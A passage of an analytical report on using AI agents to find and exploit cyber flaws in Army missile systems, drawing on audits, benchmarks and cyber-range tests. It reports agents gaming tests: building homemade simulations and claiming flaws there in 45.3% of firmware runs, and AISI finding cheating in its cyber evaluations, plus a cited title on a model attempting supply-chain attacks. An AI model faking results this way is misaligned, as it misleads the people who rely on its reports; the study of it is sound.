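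False alarms were common even with the better method. Most of the suspected flaws that agents reported in Windows drivers were false, and people still had to sort through them. In one firmware image, an agent reported blank encryption keys as a vulnerability, then withdrew the finding after captured radio traffic indicated that the device never used that part of the code. Bajaj and colleagues used general-purpose models from the first half of 2026, so newer or more specialised models may raise fewer false alarms.

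Because real flaws are rare, even an accurate agent can report more false alarms than real flaws, which is why false alarms take up so much effort. Suppose an agent checks 200 suspicious places in a weapon's code, of which 10 are real flaws. If it detects 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless places, it reports 9 real flaws and 19 false alarms (10% of 190). Only 32% of its 28 findings are real, even though it judges 90% of the places correctly.

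The agent would still be useful. If an engineer takes one day to test each place, the agent reduces the work from 200 days to 28 but misses one real flaw. Whether the time saved justifies missing that flaw depends on which flaw it is.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 10 findings, of which 8 are real, but it would also discard one more real flaw. This works only if the second check fails for different reasons from the first. Asking the same model to confirm its findings would not be enough, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. For the Windows drivers, Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution, which calculates whether any input could trigger the suspected fault. This eliminated many false findings, though they limited it to short stretches of code to keep the calculation manageable.

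### Building attack paths

An attacker can rarely achieve everything through a single weakness. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in cybersecurity, describes attack path modelling as mapping all the feasible routes from a first point of compromise to a final objective. In the invented battery, an attacker might move from a maintenance computer to the internal network, and then produce a false readiness report.

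Software has built such attack paths for two decades. MulVAL, for example, derives them logically from facts about a network and rules about what an attacker can do. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the facts and rules. ATAG, one of the systems in the survey, uses a language model to help produce them from ordinary text. Another, Aurora, turns intelligence reports into a formal planning problem, which a conventional planner solves. Seekr's promise of an environment "informed" by threat intelligence could mean something similar, with paths limited to what a known adversary can do.

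The division of labour is sensible because a language model that writes a whole path may include an impossible step. Radaideh and Khreis give the example of a model that predicts an attack on firmware for a service that exists only in the cloud. A logical engine would reject that step if it had the right facts, but it would also accept any wrong fact the model supplied and build on it.

Huang and colleagues add probabilities to the paths. ASTRAL feeds them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events before it. Suppose an attacker can try two independent paths against the invented battery. On path A, the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, each assuming that the previous step worked. On path B, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5.

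An attacker has to complete every step in a path, so the steps' probabilities multiply. Path A's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%, and path B's is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. The chance that both fail is 0.94 × 0.97 = 0.912, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8.8%. The table shows what happens if engineers make a single step five times harder.

| Change | Path A | Path B | At least one succeeds |
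|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3% | 8.8% |
| Second step of path A falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.2% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Second step of path B falls from 0.6 to 0.12 | 6% | 0.6% | 6.6% |

The same effort achieves more on path A because that path was more likely. Making any of its three steps five times harder has the same effect, so the engineers can pick the cheapest one to fix. If both paths shared a step, one fix would weaken both, and finding shared steps is one of the best reasons to draw the paths.

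The result depends on the accuracy of the step probabilities, and nobody has a table of how often attackers succeed against missile launchers. If each figure on path A should be one and a half times as high, the path succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 6%. A language model will produce a number for every step even without such data, which makes the final figure of 8.8% look like a measurement. Analysts would do better to give a range for each step and check whether the ranking of the fixes changes. In this example, the first fix stays ahead unless path B is the likelier route.

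### Testing exploits

An exploit that works on a realistic copy of the weapon (a testbed) is the strongest evidence that a finding is real. The testbed may be emulated or contain real equipment fed with simulated inputs, as in the missile centre's laboratories.

The main attraction of using agents here is speed. An agent can write test programs for many suspected flaws while an engineer is still setting up the first one. Agents have more trouble building the testbed. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE numbers of 30 known flaws in internet-connected devices. The agents had to obtain the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. Five models made three attempts at each flaw, and only 8 of the 150 pairings of model and flaw (5.3%) succeeded on the real firmware.

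Several attempts failed because the agent could not obtain the firmware, which the Army could provide. Agents did best where the firmware ran on the same type of processor as the test machine, or where a complete version for emulation existed. They almost always failed on devices that needed complicated emulation of proprietary hardware, and a weapon's computers are likely to be more like those devices. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

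The way the agents failed is more troubling. In 45.3% of the runs, the agent replaced the real device with a simulation it had built and demonstrated the flaw there. This proves only that the agent built the flaw into its simulation. He and colleagues therefore gave no credit for running or triggering anything except the real firmware. An Army testbed would need the same rule, with logs that come from the equipment itself and that the agent cannot write.

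Even a test that was actually run can give a misleading result. Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and provided a demonstration of each, but many were false alarms. Some demonstrations worked only under test conditions that differed from real use. For a weapon, the difference might be in timing, a hardware switch, or a safety device that the emulator leaves out.

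People also have to do the parts of the work that software cannot. In the firmware work, an agent asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic and recommended brands and models. In a missile laboratory, engineers would connect the equipment, decide what the agent may access, and keep its commands from reaching live missiles.

Test results could help improve the model. SeekrFlow offers reinforcement tuning, in which a model produces answers and is trained to favour those that score well. The scoring methods that Seekr and its manuals describe compare an answer with a reference answer by matching text, checking numbers or using another language model. For exploits, a better score would be whether the test worked on the real target. Seekr would probably have to connect test results to the scoring itself, and it would have to exclude results from homemade simulations,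 or the training would reward the behaviour that He and colleagues observed.

### Ranking by effect on the mission

The final step is to decide which findings engineers should spend their limited time on. Ordinary security tools sort findings by a severity score from 0 to 10, which describes how bad a flaw is in general. SMSI multiplies this score by the strength of the link between a technique and a protective measure. Log4Shell, with a severity of 10, therefore goes to the top of the list whether the affected computer controls a weapon or does clerical work. Radaideh and Khreis list the importance of each component and its exposure to outside networks as future additions.

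Ranking by mission can produce a very different order. Suppose that path A in the earlier example disables one of the invented battery's four launchers, while path B disables the control station, which puts all four out of action. Path A has a 6% chance of removing 25% of the battery's firepower, an average loss of 1.5%. Path B has a 3% chance of removing all of it, an average loss of 3%. Path B therefore ranks first, although it is only half as likely to succeed. Making one step of path B five times harder saves an average of 2.4 percentage points of firepower, compared with 1.2 points for the same change to path A.

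Even this measure is crude, because the damage does not rise in proportion to the number of launchers lost. Losing one launcher may make no difference in a small attack but lead to the loss of the whole airfield in a large one. Engineers can get a better answer by simulating raids on the damaged battery. A language model could set up the runs, summarise the results and explain in plain words why one flaw matters more than another. It should not replace the simulation with its own estimate of how a battle would go, because engineers cannot tell from a fluent explanation whether the estimate is accurate.

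Operators would also need to review the ranking. In the hypothetical battery, whether a false report endangers the mission depends on a habitual radio call to the launcher, which the documents the agents have read may not mention.

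## What audits and tests of real weapon systems have found

Seekr argues that its agents are needed because manual analysis leaves vulnerabilities undetected. Government auditors and testers broadly agree that it does, and they wrote about undetected flaws years before Seekr existed. But they have also found weapons with serious flaws that the responsible office already knew about and had not fixed, and a faster search would do little about those.

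### How the Pentagon tests weapons for cyber flaws

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its latest review, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), lists six phases of cyber testing. In the first two, engineers work out what security the weapon needs and how an attacker might get in. The next two are tests during development, and the last two are part of operational testing, in which a trained unit uses the weapon in realistic conditions.

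The early planning often includes a *cyber table-top exercise*, a war game on paper. *Weapon Centric Cyber Developmental Test Capability* (Elkins, 2019) describes how the Redstone Test Center, an Army test organisation, runs one. The participants break the weapon down into its parts and the mission into its steps, then add intelligence about the threat. They finish with a ranked list of things to test because, as Elkins wrote, "We can't defend or test everything."

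For the invented missile battery, someone playing the attacker might propose sending the control station a false fault report. The engineers would argue about whether the station would accept it, and a former crew member would explain what the crew would do next. The exercise is cheap because nobody touches any equipment, but it will miss any flaw that nobody in the room suspects. Of the existing steps, this is the closest to what Seekr's agents would do, and Elkins's colleagues were already building a tool to automate parts of it in 2019.

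In a *cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment*, testers examine the real system with the help of the people who run it. They would scan the battery's computers, read its settings and try the forged report, which might show that the control station accepts it. In an *adversarial assessment*, a red team acts as a particular enemy against a unit equipped with the weapon, and the testers measure the effect on the mission and how well the defenders respond. This test would show whether the crew notices the forgery before a working launcher is taken out of action.

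This differs from checking compliance, where officials confirm that a system has the required security controls, such as passwords and access rules. Elkins thought the Pentagon's standard approval process was mostly a compliance check and argued that weapons needed testing against threats. The best-known audit of weapon security contains good evidence for his view.

### The 2018 audit

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is based on reports of cyber tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine programme offices. GAO chose the nine offices by judgement, so the interviews do not represent all programmes, and it withheld the names of the weapons. Most of the weapons were still in development, so some of their flaws may have disappeared before troops received them.

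Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could endanger the mission. Testers often got in easily. One two-person team gained access to a weapon in an hour and took full control in a day. Another team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

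One test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months trying to break in. That seems right, but the example still shows that some of the flaws were basic enough to find without an advanced AI system.

The controls that officials relied on did not always work. One weapon restricted what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Many programme officials still told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment.

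Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no clear reason. On a third system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it.

The finding that matters most for Seekr's contract is that some known flaws had not been fixed. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. In another case, testers exploited ten flaws found in earlier assessments. These cases come from two test reports out of an unstated number, so they do not show how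 often known flaws in weapons are fixed in general.

GAO also concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its weapons' vulnerabilities, which is the best public support for Seekr's premise. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. They generally left out industrial control systems and devices that do not connect to the internet, and they did not look for counterfeit parts. In at least one case, they could not attack the contractor's network that the weapon relied on.

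AI agents could help with some of these limits by reading code for months before a test team arrives, so that the team can make better use of its 41 hours. Testers would still need permission to attack a contractor's network, and agents would not find a counterfeit chip from a system's manual.

Some programme officials dismissed the test results because the testers had received design information that an enemy would lack. The test organisations replied that real adversaries have far more time and money. The officials' objection looks especially weak for Patriot and THAAD. Wyche and Pieratt (2017), in *Securing the Army's Weapon Systems and Supply Chain against Cyber Attack*, wrote that hackers had downloaded blueprints and technical data on both systems and returned through a backdoor to collect updates. They relied on a 2014 journal article and did not suggest that anyone took control of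 a battery. Still, the Army should assume that a capable enemy has read some of the documents that Seekr's agents would read.

### Section 1647 and the missile centre's earlier work

Congress had already required the Pentagon, in section 1647 of the defence authorisation act for 2016, to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019 and to develop ways of reducing the risks. According to Wyche and Pieratt, the act authorised $200 million for this work.

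The reviews concentrated on weapons already in service, some of which had reached troops without a cyber test. The Pentagon had no permanent process for rechecking such weapons. GAO reported that officials were compiling existing information and running some new tests, so an evaluation did not necessarily include a new attack by testers. For two types of mission, officials also tried to add cyber attacks to large military exercises to learn how a flaw in one system would affect the others. Results for individual weapons are not public.

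The Army's missile centre took part in this work under its former name, the Aviation and Missile Research, Development, and Engineering Center. Ken Pruitt, who led its cyber work, described two goals. One was to "bake in" cyber resilience when designing new weapons, so that they could complete a mission while under cyber attack. The other was to reduce critical vulnerabilities in weapons already in service.

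For the second goal, the centre had a detailed process meant to report only validated vulnerabilities. The next step was to develop a mitigation. Pruitt did not explain how the engineers validated a flaw, but he wrote that mitigation requires people to identify weaknesses, validate their impact, assess the risk and put solutions in place. Finding a suspicious line of code would complete only the first of these steps.

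It is not publicly known whether the centre still follows this rule. If it does, an agent's report would start an investigation, and the centre would benefit little from an agent that produced more suspicions unless the agent also helped to test them.

Pruitt's team was also developing ways to detect attacks while a weapon is operating. One project monitored the data link, another protected the radar, and a third dealt with MIL-STD-1553, a standard for the wiring that carries messages between devices in many military vehicles and aircraft. Such defences can help even when nobody has found the flaw being exploited, because they look for the attack itself.

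Calling the Army's existing analysis "manual" is also a simplification. The U.S. Army's (2025) agenda for an aviation cybersecurity event in October 2025 includes several automated tools. One uses machine learning to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Another removes unneeded code from embedded systems, and a third, which the Army owns, keeps lists of software components and warns of known flaws in them. An engineer from the missile centre spoke at the event. The centre may not use the tools demonstrated there, but the Army was clearly looking at alternatives to reading code by hand three months before Seekr's announcement.

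### The position in 2025 and 2026

Cyber testing has become a standard requirement since 2018, but many programmes do it late. GAO found in 2026 that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cyber assessments before the relevant milestones. Among programmes on a faster track meant to produce results within five years, 4 of 19 had done or planned the recommended assessments before moving to the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

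Late testing makes vulnerabilities harder to fix because little time or money remains before the weapon enters service. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, for example, plans to run two important developmental cybersecurity tests after production starts. GAO judged programmes against 2020 guidance, which the Pentagon has since replaced with a new guidebook and manual. It is too early to tell whether programmes will test earlier as a result.

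The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent evaluator of weapons. It assessed the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable. Weakness against cyber attack was the main reason for the poor ratings.

The 50% figure is higher than the 30% of systems (40 of 132) that DOT&E rated survivable over the previous nine years, but it covers only 12 systems, so two different verdicts would have reduced it to a third. Both percentages also cover survivability against physical attack, so they don't measure cyber security alone. DOT&E also reported that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testing that year, a limitation similar to what GAO had reported in 2018.

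DOT&E now has fewer people to do this work, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader in May 2025. Even before the cut, the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new technologies, including AI and cyber warfare, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). Carroll Quade, who signed the annual report in March 2026, was performing the director's duties without holding the post permanently.

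The effect of the cut is hard to measure from outside. DOT&E's list of missile-defence tests for fiscal year 2025 includes three devoted to cyber security. DOT&E staff observed the one in October 2024 but neither of the two in July 2025, after Hegseth's order. Their absence may be unrelated to the cut, because they had also missed most of the other missile-defence tests before it. The services and the Missile Defense Agency conduct the tests, so the cut mainly reduces independent checking.

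### Patriot, THAAD and the new radar

The list of tests comes from DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the chapter of its annual report that covers the network of radars, interceptors and command systems that includes THAAD and works with Patriot. DOT&E named cyber attack as one of the network's five greatest challenges, as it had the year before. It wrote that the network has an "extensive cyber-attack surface", meaning many places where an attacker could try to get in. It also wrote that nobody had rigorously tested the whole network in realistic conditions.

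The Missile Defense Agency has tested at least one of the parts. In July 2025 it ran a cooperative and an adversarial assessment on an operational AN/TPY-2, the type of radar that THAAD uses. This radar can also serve as a separate forward sensor, and DOT&E did not specify which role the test covered. But an attack on one part can affect others, and a test of the radar alone would not show whether false data from it could mislead a distant battery.

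The agency has had trouble carrying out the larger tests it planned. DOT&E blamed delays in other tests, unavailable equipment, and parts of the network that the agency later decided it could not test in their current form. More findings from AI agents would not solve these problems, and would add to the demand for tests that the agency already struggles to hold.

DOT&E says little about cyber flaws in THAAD and Patriot themselves. THAAD has shot down real missiles in the defence of Israel, and its developers have been updating its hardware and software in response to combat. DOT&E wants those updates to go through proper operational testing. It does not have access to the Army data it needs to judge Patriot's performance, and the network's simulations lack an accredited Patriot model. A new Patriot software build was due to begin operational testing in fiscal year 2026.

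According to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, the Army tested three prototypes of Patriot's new radar between July and December 2024, in trials that included both kinds of cyber assessment. The results are classified. The Army plans to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027, after more tests in 2026. Those tests will not cover cyber security, and the radars used in them will differ from the production version.

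The omission matters because the radar will share data through the Army's new air-defence command system, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System. In 2018 GAO warned that connecting a secure new system to an older one can put the new one at risk. The Army is making this kind of connection with Patriot, an older system. A 2024 test of the radar's prototypes also cannot cover every connection the radar will have on Guam.

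Most of the details are classified, so the public cannot find out which flaws testers found in Patriot or THAAD, how serious they were, or whether the Army has fixed them. DOT&E keeps the cyber results for the new radar in a classified report and planned another classified report, on the whole missile-defence network, for February 2026. GAO left details out of its examples so that nobody could identify the weapons.

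This secrecy could make the weapons look either better or worse than they are, because a serious flaw in Patriot and its successful repair would both be secret. Outsiders also cannot check how many flaws the centre's analysts have missed. The public record is therefore much better evidence of how the Pentagon tests and repairs weapons than of any one weapon's present condition.

### Proving that software is correct

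Instead of searching for flaws one by one, engineers can use *formal methods*. They write down exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code obeys. A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. In the invented battery, engineers might prove that the control station never accepts a readiness report without a valid digital signature from a launcher. They would not have to think of every forged message an attacker might send.

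The Army tried this approach in 2024 on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The test was part of Assured Micropatching, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme's tools repair embedded software when only the binary code survives, which could make them useful for old weapons. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) says that even if a red team hacked the vehicle, the team could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. The paper does not report how long the red team had, which attacks it tried, or how much work the protection took.

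In a DARPA test on an unmanned helicopter, a red team first broke into the flight-control computer and took over the whole aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt parts of the software using formal methods and gave the same team six weeks of unrestricted access, but it could not get in. Next, they let the attackers start inside a non-essential part of the system. The attackers could not spread from there or disrupt the flight, and the safety pilots did not notice anything wrong.

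The helicopter test is impressive because the same attackers had succeeded before the change. The aircraft also kept flying safely with an intruder in its computer system, a benefit that a list of vulnerabilities cannot provide. DARPA's estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities is much weaker evidence, because Mills and colleagues did not explain how DARPA reached it and all three work with the agency.

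A proof also depends on the engineers having written down the right requirement. Engineers could prove that the invented battery's planning software works exactly as designed, and the battery would still have its system vulnerability. An attacker who took over a real launcher could also send a false report with a valid signature. Finding such mistakes requires the kind of system-level and mission-level analysis that Seekr promises, so agents could be useful even for software that engineers have proved correct.

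Formal methods have not spread widely through the Army. Mills and colleagues described the successes so far as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed". They believe the tools can protect older systems, but also quoted an Army general who wants to apply them from the start because retrofitting weapons is so undesirable. For Patriot, the realistic use is probably to protect a few critical programs, such as the one that accepts launch commands, and leave most of the old code alone.

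### Finding, confirming or fixing

Three tasks could be holding the Army back: finding possible flaws, confirming that they are real and matter to the mission, and fixing them. Seekr's announcement is mostly about finding flaws, although the company also promises to generate exploits, which would help confirm them.

Tests miss vulnerabilities because teams have too little time and leave out whole categories of equipment. An adversary may need only one flaw that the Army has missed. But the 2018 audit also found that testers had got into weapons quickly with simple tools, which suggests that many programmes had easy-to-find flaws that they weren't dealing with.

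For missile defence, recent evidence suggests more strongly that the bottleneck is confirming flaws. The Missile Defense Agency has struggled to hold the large tests that would show how an attack affects the mission, and independent testers cannot see the Army's performance data on Patriot. The missile centre reports only validated flaws, so its engineers must also spend time checking each suspected one. Agents that write good test programs could reduce some of this work if the laboratory has equipment to run them on.

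The most direct evidence of failure is in repairing flaws, where one programme had fixed only 1 of 20. That case is at least eight years old, but the causes of slow repair remain. Officials at one programme told GAO they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations.

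Snyder and Heitzenrater noted that weight, heat and delay limit the changes engineers can make to a weapon's computers. Flaws in the architecture, such as a single part on which everything depends, may be impossible to correct late in a weapon's life. They also found that Air Force policy did not generally require units to tell programme offices about cyber incidents, so the people responsible for repairs might never hear about a problem in the field.

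Programme offices have also lost staff. One office told GAO that 38% of its core personnel left between December 2024 and December 2025 and that it had replaced only a third of them. Most repairs to cyber flaws would have to be made through upgrades that these offices manage, though GAO did not link the staff losses to unrepaired flaws.

The evidence therefore points most strongly to fixing flaws as the bottleneck for weapons in general. For missile defence, confirming that flaws are real is at least as serious a bottleneck. A made-up example shows why this matters for Seekr. Suppose analysts find 60 possible flaws in a weapon each year. The laboratory has time to test 20, half of those turn out to be real, and the programme office can fix four.

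| Change | Possible flaws | Tested | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Agents triple the search | 180 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Agents also double the testing | 180 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

The office fixes four flaws in every case. The agents could still make the weapon safer by helping the office choose the worst four out of 20 confirmed flaws instead of 10. They could also tell crews about the other flaws, so that crews can use workarounds, such as the radio call to the launcher, until a repair arrives.

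## Controlled tests of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws

In controlled tests, AI agents have become good at finding software flaws and proving they are real, but are much less reliable at repairing them. The agents improved so fast during 2026 that results from the start of the year are a poor guide to current models. Nearly all the tests used ordinary software or office networks, which share only some features with a missile battery.

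### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran one of the largest of these tests, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. DARPA wanted systems that could, without human help, find and patch flaws in the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and banks rely on. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and its system worked alone for about 143 hours.

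The scored part of the final had 48 challenges, which the organisers built from 24 real software projects written in C and Java. The challenges contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written themselves so that they could not have been in any model's training data. A system scored points for an input that set off a flaw, for instance by crashing the program. It scored more for a patch that removed the flaw and left everything else working. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

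Together, the seven systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems in the final also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched.

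The 86% is a combined score that no single system matched. The winning team, Team Atlanta, proved 43 different flaws. Many of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, without any language model, on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63. They concluded that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

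Language models helped most when the search was limited to a recent code change. In 32 of the challenges, the organisers supplied such a change and asked only for flaws in it. These challenges accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws that the systems found and the fuzzer had missed. This is a reason for the Army to try agents on new software, such as the latest Patriot build, before giving them decades of old code.

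Much of the difference between the teams' scores came from systems breaking down. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had compiled it, which is the most likely reason two of the leading systems stalled. A third stopped for good when its central computer ran out of memory. The software being tested came from popular, well-maintained projects. Missile software that depends on old compilers and unusual equipment would probably cause more of these failures, and Seekr's engineers would have to fix them before the quality of the model mattered.

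One task in the final resembled work that the missile centre's analysts already do. The organisers sent out 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, 8 real and 5 false, and the systems had to tell them apart. One team's system judged 10 correctly and another's 9. Thirteen warnings are too few for a precise estimate, but an error rate of around a quarter would still leave the laboratory with a lot of work.

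### What each flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from second-placed Trail of Bits, defines a task as any single success, whether a proof, a patch, a correct judgement on a warning, or a report linking these together. The figure is therefore not the average cost of finding a flaw.

The slides list total spending of $359,000, which would mean about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues' published submission counts imply only about 430 correct answers without duplicates. Repeated submissions may explain the gap, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

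Dividing the total by the 79 different flaws that the systems found, 54 planted and 25 real, gives a more useful figure of about $4,500 per flaw. Team Atlanta alone spent $103,300 to prove 43 flaws, or about $2,400 each. Either figure is probably less than the cost of a month of a security engineer's time. Neither includes the two years that the teams spent building their systems or the organisers' work preparing the software.

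### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The teams submitted 202 different patches in the final, and about half were correct. Team Atlanta got 84% right, and one cautious team submitted 11 patches, all correct. Two others got less than a third right, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two challenges.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two simpler agents, one of which was Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They gave each agent an input that triggered the flaw and asked for a repair. Software checked whether the patched program compiled, no longer failed on that input and still passed its own tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed these checks and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong.

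Some of the patches stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests did not cover. One patch to an image library removed the flaw but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In a radar program, a similar error might shift a track slightly and still pass every routine check. The Army would therefore have to put a machine-written patch through the same slow laboratory tests as one written by a person.

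Both agents used models from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The automatic checks would still be weak, because a program's own tests cover only what its developers thought to test.

### Benchmarks of real flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so other researchers have built tests from real flaws in developers' code. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. This is closer to confirming a suspected flaw, which is the bottleneck in missile defence, than to finding a new one.

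The best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark appeared in mid-2025. That score is now only a historical baseline, because it predates all the models in the 2026 tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from June 2026 that covers the whole job of finding a flaw, proving it and repairing it, using 920 real flaws from 139 projects.

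Some benchmarks have already become too easy. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test. A perfect score cannot show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

Models are still far from a perfect score on FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular. It gives a model 226 goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some goals require the model to discover a new flaw, and others can be achieved through a known one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of the goals and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 34.

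| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard goals than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were rough. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a modern mobile device, and wrote working exploits for them. For the browser test, Irregular switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have. The model did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

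FrontierCyber is better evidence for Seekr's promise of "novel exploits" than the AI Cyber Challenge, which required only an input that triggered the flaw. Software can now write new exploits for real products at least some of the time. A missile battery may be easier to exploit than a fully hardened product in some ways, since testers found default passwords in weapons before 2018. But its software is much less familiar to a model than a popular database is.

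### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates that of a small, weakly defended company, and the full attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16.

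A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range with the security firm SpecterOps. The range, Zero Energy, is a company network with strong security controls. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route for the model to discover. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised the network in every completed run.

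| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run of all took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The times and costs are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

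Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) described three conditions that made success in the test easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result may overstate how easily they could break in from the planned starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the extra access was not enough by itself.

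These conditions are a good reason not to conclude that a criminal could use the public version to break into any company. They matter less for the Army, which would be testing its own equipment. Army testers would need a model that did not refuse these tasks, and in a cooperative assessment the operators help them and nobody tries to stop them. The lack of defenders is also more realistic than it sounds, since the operators in GAO's 2018 audit often failed to notice intruders.

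A more serious limit is that Zero Energy imitates a company's computers, which are probably far more familiar to the models than those in a missile battery.

An Army project would have to spend its money mainly on building the test system. At $168 a run, a Phase I budget of $250,000 would pay for almost 1,500 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. But AISI took five months to build that network, which GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into in less than a day, and a realistic copy of a missile battery would be harder to build.

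Results like these also go out of date quickly. AISI measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete reliably. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would have more than quadrupled between Seekr's announcement and December 2026. AISI also found that newer models were ahead of the trend.

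In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. As with the homemade simulations in He and colleagues' firmware test, a high score is convincing only if the testers have checked how the model achieved it.

### Tests closer to a weapon

Two projects in the AI Cyber Challenge would have made a good test of embedded software: FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, which handles their network traffic. The organisers left both out of the scoring, along with three other projects, because they lacked fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to the part of the software being tested. Each scored project came with at least one harness, and some had dozens. The Army would probably have to write harnesses for its missile software, or have agents write them, before it could use this kind of system.

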